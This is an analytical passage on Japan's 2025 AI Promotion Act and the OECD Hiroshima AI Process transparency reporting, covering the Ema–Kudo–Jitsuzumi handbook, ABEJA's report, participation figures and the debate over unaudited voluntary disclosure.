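The cabinet adopted the bill on 28 February 2025 and sent it to the Diet, Japan's parliament. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who had sat on the panel, explained the bill in an April newsletter, *AI新法を読み解く* (Fukuoka, 2025). The government said it proposed the bill because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and the public was increasingly uneasy about it. The Act became law on 4 June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September.

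Most of the law's 28 articles concern the government. They create an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of the whole cabinet, and require a national basic plan for AI and a guideline on its proper development and use. The government must also study cases in which misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and use the results to advise companies and others. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill included both the headquarters and the plan, and the first principle it listed was that Japan should keep its own ability to research and develop AI.

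Only Article 7 of the Act addresses companies in any substantial way, according to *日本の AI 法制* by the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). Under that article, businesses are to actively use AI and cooperate with national and local government measures. As of August 2026, the Act still had no penalties. A developer of a powerful general-purpose model does not have to notify the government before training it, file regular risk reports or report an incident by a set deadline.

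If a chatbot gave many users dangerous medical advice, the government could investigate, ask the developer for information, advise it and warn the public. The government could not use this Act to fine the developer or order it to withdraw the product. Product safety, criminal and privacy laws would still apply where their conditions were met, as the supporters of existing law intended.

Guidelines have supplied most of the detail since then. The Strategic Headquarters adopted the guideline required by the Act on 19 December 2025, and the separate AI guidelines for business reached version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Following them is voluntary, but One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to assume they can ignore them. In its second basic plan, adopted on 14 July 2026, the cabinet promised "active and constant review" of the system, including the Act.

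Other members of the panel discussed the bill publicly under their own names. Fukuoka did so in a newsletter, and Hirano (2025) in a lecture, *AI法案とAI制度研究会*, which focused on the bill's response to risk. There is no known signed or quoted comment by Kudo on the finished Act, and no known record of later committee work by her on it.

The Act can still be judged by the tests in Kudo's August 2024 opinion. It is flexible, since officials can revise the guidelines without going back to the Diet. It does less well on her demand for a reasonably detailed statute, because the Diet left the executive to decide most of what AI companies should do. This matters less while the guidelines are voluntary. If the promised review leads to binding duties, the Diet would have to settle much more in the Act to meet her test.

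## Company transparency reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

The AI Promotion Act does not require developers to report on how they manage risk, but they can do so through a voluntary scheme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2025, Kudo helped lead work on a handbook for companies that want to take part.

### How the reporting framework works

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. By December its members had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions developers should take, including assessing risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, and helping people recognise AI-generated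 content.

The code is voluntary, so the G7 needed a way to see whether companies were following it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the reporting system to a ministerial declaration of March 2024. The OECD then designed a questionnaire, tested it that summer and opened it to companies in February 2025.

To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The test for "advanced AI" is loose, since the OECD's definition covers almost any system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. The first participants included OpenAI, Google and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

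The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The first sections covered how an organisation finds and rates risks and what it does about them, including testing, data quality, privacy and cybersecurity. The next sections covered what the organisation publishes about its systems, how it trains staff and handles incidents, and how users can tell they are dealing with AI. The last two covered safety research and wider benefits to society, such as public education about AI.

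The organisation fills in an online form and attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't check whether the answers are true.

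Participants that commit to the code and complete the form appear under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. They must report again every year. The OECD may remove an organisation that gave false information or acted against its own report, but it does not verify the substance of reports, so someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

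### The handbook

*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) explains how a company can prepare a transparency report. Arisa Ema studies science and technology in society at the University of Tokyo, and Toshiya Jitsuzumi is a professor of policy studies at Chuo University. They and Kudo led the task force that produced the handbook and signed its foreword, dated 27 November 2025. Ema's laboratory coordinated the drafting, and the organisers' account of the launch, *AIガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2025), credits it with the leading role. Neither source identifies which parts Kudo wrote.

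The handbook is for organisations that already have some AI governance and want to describe it publicly. The first half, an overview, gives executives reasons to publish a report and describes its likely readers, such as regulators, investors and corporate customers checking a supplier. The second half is a practical guide for the employee who has to produce the report.

That employee first assembles a team and collects what the company has already written, such as risk policies, rules for staff and technical blog posts. The team then decides whether the company is reporting as a developer or a service provider, whom it is addressing, and whether it will describe one model, one service or the whole organisation. Departments draft the sections they know best and meet to settle differences, and management approves the text before it goes to the OECD. Each annual update should explain what has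 improved.

A supporting spreadsheet gives a typical answer and a more detailed one for each question, both generalised from reports companies filed in April 2025. It also has space for a deadline and the name of the person responsible, so departments can pass it around. The sample answers help newcomers understand obscure questions, but they also make it easy to copy wording that describes another company's practice. Ema and colleagues caution that the samples are not definitive and tell companies to adapt them.

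Their best advice is that a company that has not yet put a safeguard in place should say so, and explain why and when it expects to act, rather than leave the question blank or hide the gap behind general language. A customer can use that information more easily than a vague assurance.

The handbook describes the AI Promotion Act as making businesses responsible for transparency and accountability, which is a strong reading given how little the Act requires of companies. At the launch, Ema said that taking part in HAIP would not in itself mean complying with the Act, but could help companies work out what they might have to disclose.

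### From internal practice to published answer

The AI company ABEJA filed its report nine days before the date on the handbook. At ABEJA, anyone planning to develop an AI system must first consult the legal team, which assesses the risks and sets safeguards. The system must then pass predefined tests before release. Large rounds of additional training follow similar steps.

ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes this routine across its answers to several questions. To explain how it identifies and evaluates risks throughout a system's life, ABEJA said that staff consult the risk team at the planning stage, before release and when they make major improvements, and that the team studies past incidents and talks to specialists. In its answer about what it does to address risks, ABEJA described the mandatory consultation, the safeguards and the rule that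 it releases only systems that pass their tests. It gave retraining the model as an example when asked how test results lead to action.

A company following the handbook would reach these answers by finding the internal rule, asking the legal team to confirm that consultation is compulsory, and having a manager approve the wording.

A customer can learn from ABEJA's answers who makes the decisions and at what point, but not which tests it uses, what the pass marks are or whether any system has ever failed. ABEJA left the optional space for supporting documents empty in all seven sections. It did not say whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, replying only that its rules prohibit them. It said that it offered no rewards to people who report vulnerabilities.

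The weakest answer is on copyright. ABEJA wrote that it prevents output resembling its training data by training on an enormous volume of data. A large dataset reduces the influence of any single work, but a model can still reproduce passages that appear many times in the dataset. The OECD published this answer alongside the sounder ones without comment.

### The launch event and the Rakuten award

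The University of Tokyo and the Japan Deep Learning Association launched the handbook in Tokyo on 27 November 2025, with the support of the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and Kudo's Osaka centre, among others. Kudo moderated a session in which eight participating companies spoke for a minute each. She said the purpose of the session was to find out what incentives companies had to take part.

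Companies had both political and commercial incentives to report. Miho Naganuma of NEC expected the framework to influence Japanese policy and wanted industry to be heard before its design was settled. Muneki Nemoto of NTT reported more enquiries from institutional investors and from other global companies, most of them Japanese. Both NEC and NTT had joined the discussions on the framework in 2024, so they helped shape the questions they later answered.

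Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA said that an invitation from Ema was a major reason for joining. Furukawa had handled the company's AI governance alone since 2020, and writing the report exposed blind spots. But some questions were hard to interpret, including what the OECD meant by "unreasonable risk". Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten said that departments working separately on AI had gained a shared understanding of what the group was doing and found they could reuse many existing IT controls.

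Koichi Takagi of KDDI had used ChatGPT to draft answers from the company's public documents, then asked colleagues to check them. This saved a great deal of time, and Takagi recommended starting with a quick draft. Kudo closed the session by calling the advice very practical. All eight companies had already filed reports, so the audience did not hear from anyone who had decided against taking part.

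On 10 November, before the handbook came out, Rakuten (2025) announced that Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi had jointly won one of three Rakuten Technology Excellence Awards for 2025. The company honoured them for raising awareness and understanding of an international framework for AI governance under the Hiroshima process. It also credited them with leading Japan's contributions to guidelines for implementing the EU's AI Act, and with proposing practical solutions to legal problems of intellectual property, privacy and accountability.

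Rakuten had filed its own HAIP report in April 2025, its chief executive chaired the selection committee, and its staff gave feedback on the handbook. The award is therefore good evidence that a participating company valued the three researchers' work, but weaker evidence of how outsiders judged it.

### Version 2.0 and participation

Twenty-four organisations in eight countries had published reports by December 2025. Japan had the most, with nine, followed by the United States with seven. The Indian company Infosys became the 25th participant at the end of that month. The total was still 25 on 1 May 2026, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for new participants by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026).

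The OECD opened version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, and 57 organisations declared they would use it. The seven sections stayed the same, but some questions changed, and the form now combines tick-boxes with written answers. It separates the roles of model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions that apply to it (OECD, 2026). The new form covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and lets participants refer to an OECD catalogue of tools they already use. The OECD hoped that a simpler form would attract smaller companies. In the pilot, it estimated that the form would take three to four hours to complete, depending on how much information and coordination a company needed.

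Several of these changes resemble proposals in the handbook. Ema and colleagues had asked the OECD to distinguish developers from service providers, make reports easier to search and keep old versions available. Readers can now search by keyword, and first-version reports remain on the site beside the new ones. The record does not show whose advice the OECD took. Microsoft, in its own contribution to the handbook, had also asked for separate roles, and the OECD ran a pilot with organisations from seven countries.

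At the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 35 reports under version 2.0. France had ten, Japan eight and the United States seven. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which may help explain its lead. About three in five of the original participants had reported again. ABEJA, SoftBank and Preferred Networks had not, although all three had pledged to.

Fewer than half of the organisations on the OECD's list of pledges had filed by then. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. More reports may come, because the OECD has extended the filing cutoff for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

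### The debate over voluntary disclosure

The title of an article Kudo and Ema wrote for the newspaper Nikkei describes voluntary disclosure by companies as the key to securing trust in AI.

The main objection is that voluntary, unaudited reports may reward good writing more than safe practice. A careless company with skilled writers could publish a more impressive report than a careful company without them, and both would appear on the same OECD page. KDDI's experience adds to this concern, because if a chatbot can draft plausible answers from public documents in seconds, fluent answers are little evidence of effort, though KDDI did have its staff check the text.

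Some of the handbook's advice is open to this criticism. Ema and colleagues write that "what matters is the attitude toward disclosure", more than the details. This may encourage nervous companies to admit their shortcomings, but a customer choosing a medical chatbot still needs details, such as how often it gave dangerous advice in testing.

Satoshi Kurihara, president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, raised a different problem at the launch. He said the strongest technology companies are racing one another, and nothing guarantees that the winner will follow the rules. Because the scheme is voluntary, it depends mainly on the cooperation of the companies with the most to lose by slowing down.

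Supporters reply first that writing a report improves a company's internal routines. The OECD blog post *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews that University of Tokyo researchers held with 11 of the first 19 participants. Many companies said that coordinating departments, agreeing on terms and clarifying responsibilities was as valuable as the published report. Furukawa's point about blind spots and Rakuten's about a common picture fit this account. However, the companies were describing their own progress, and the interviews did not test whether any AI system became safer as a result.

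The second reply is that a common questionnaire allows comparison. The best early test of this is the OECD's 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito used the first 20 reports to describe how organisations handled each of the seven areas. This would have been much harder with 20 corporate brochures. But the analysis depended on what companies chose to write and covered only those that had volunteered.

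The first reports were also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues found that, of the 24 available by late November 2025, 13 described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on a model. A reader comparing two answers might therefore be comparing one company's general policy with another's test of a specific product. The reports also ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

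Version 2.0 makes comparison easier. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations built or deployed AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach as well as the model. Much of the danger comes from that access, since an agent that can use a payment system can do harm that the same model could not do in a chat window. These figures help regulators see which practices few organisations report, although the OECD has not confirmed that the 20 organisations do what they describe.

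Ranking the reports would put more pressure on weak companies. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants objected strongly that scores would discourage companies from joining and turn disclosure into a performance. They had a point, because a score based on unverified text would reward the skilful writing that critics worry about.

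Checking a few claims would avoid that problem. Bogen and colleagues want stronger verification and argue that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risk thoroughly. The OECD already reserves the right to request supporting information, which it does not publish. For instance, it could ask ABEJA for the test records of its latest release and check whether the system passed. A large customer, such as a government ministry, could write the same request into its contract.
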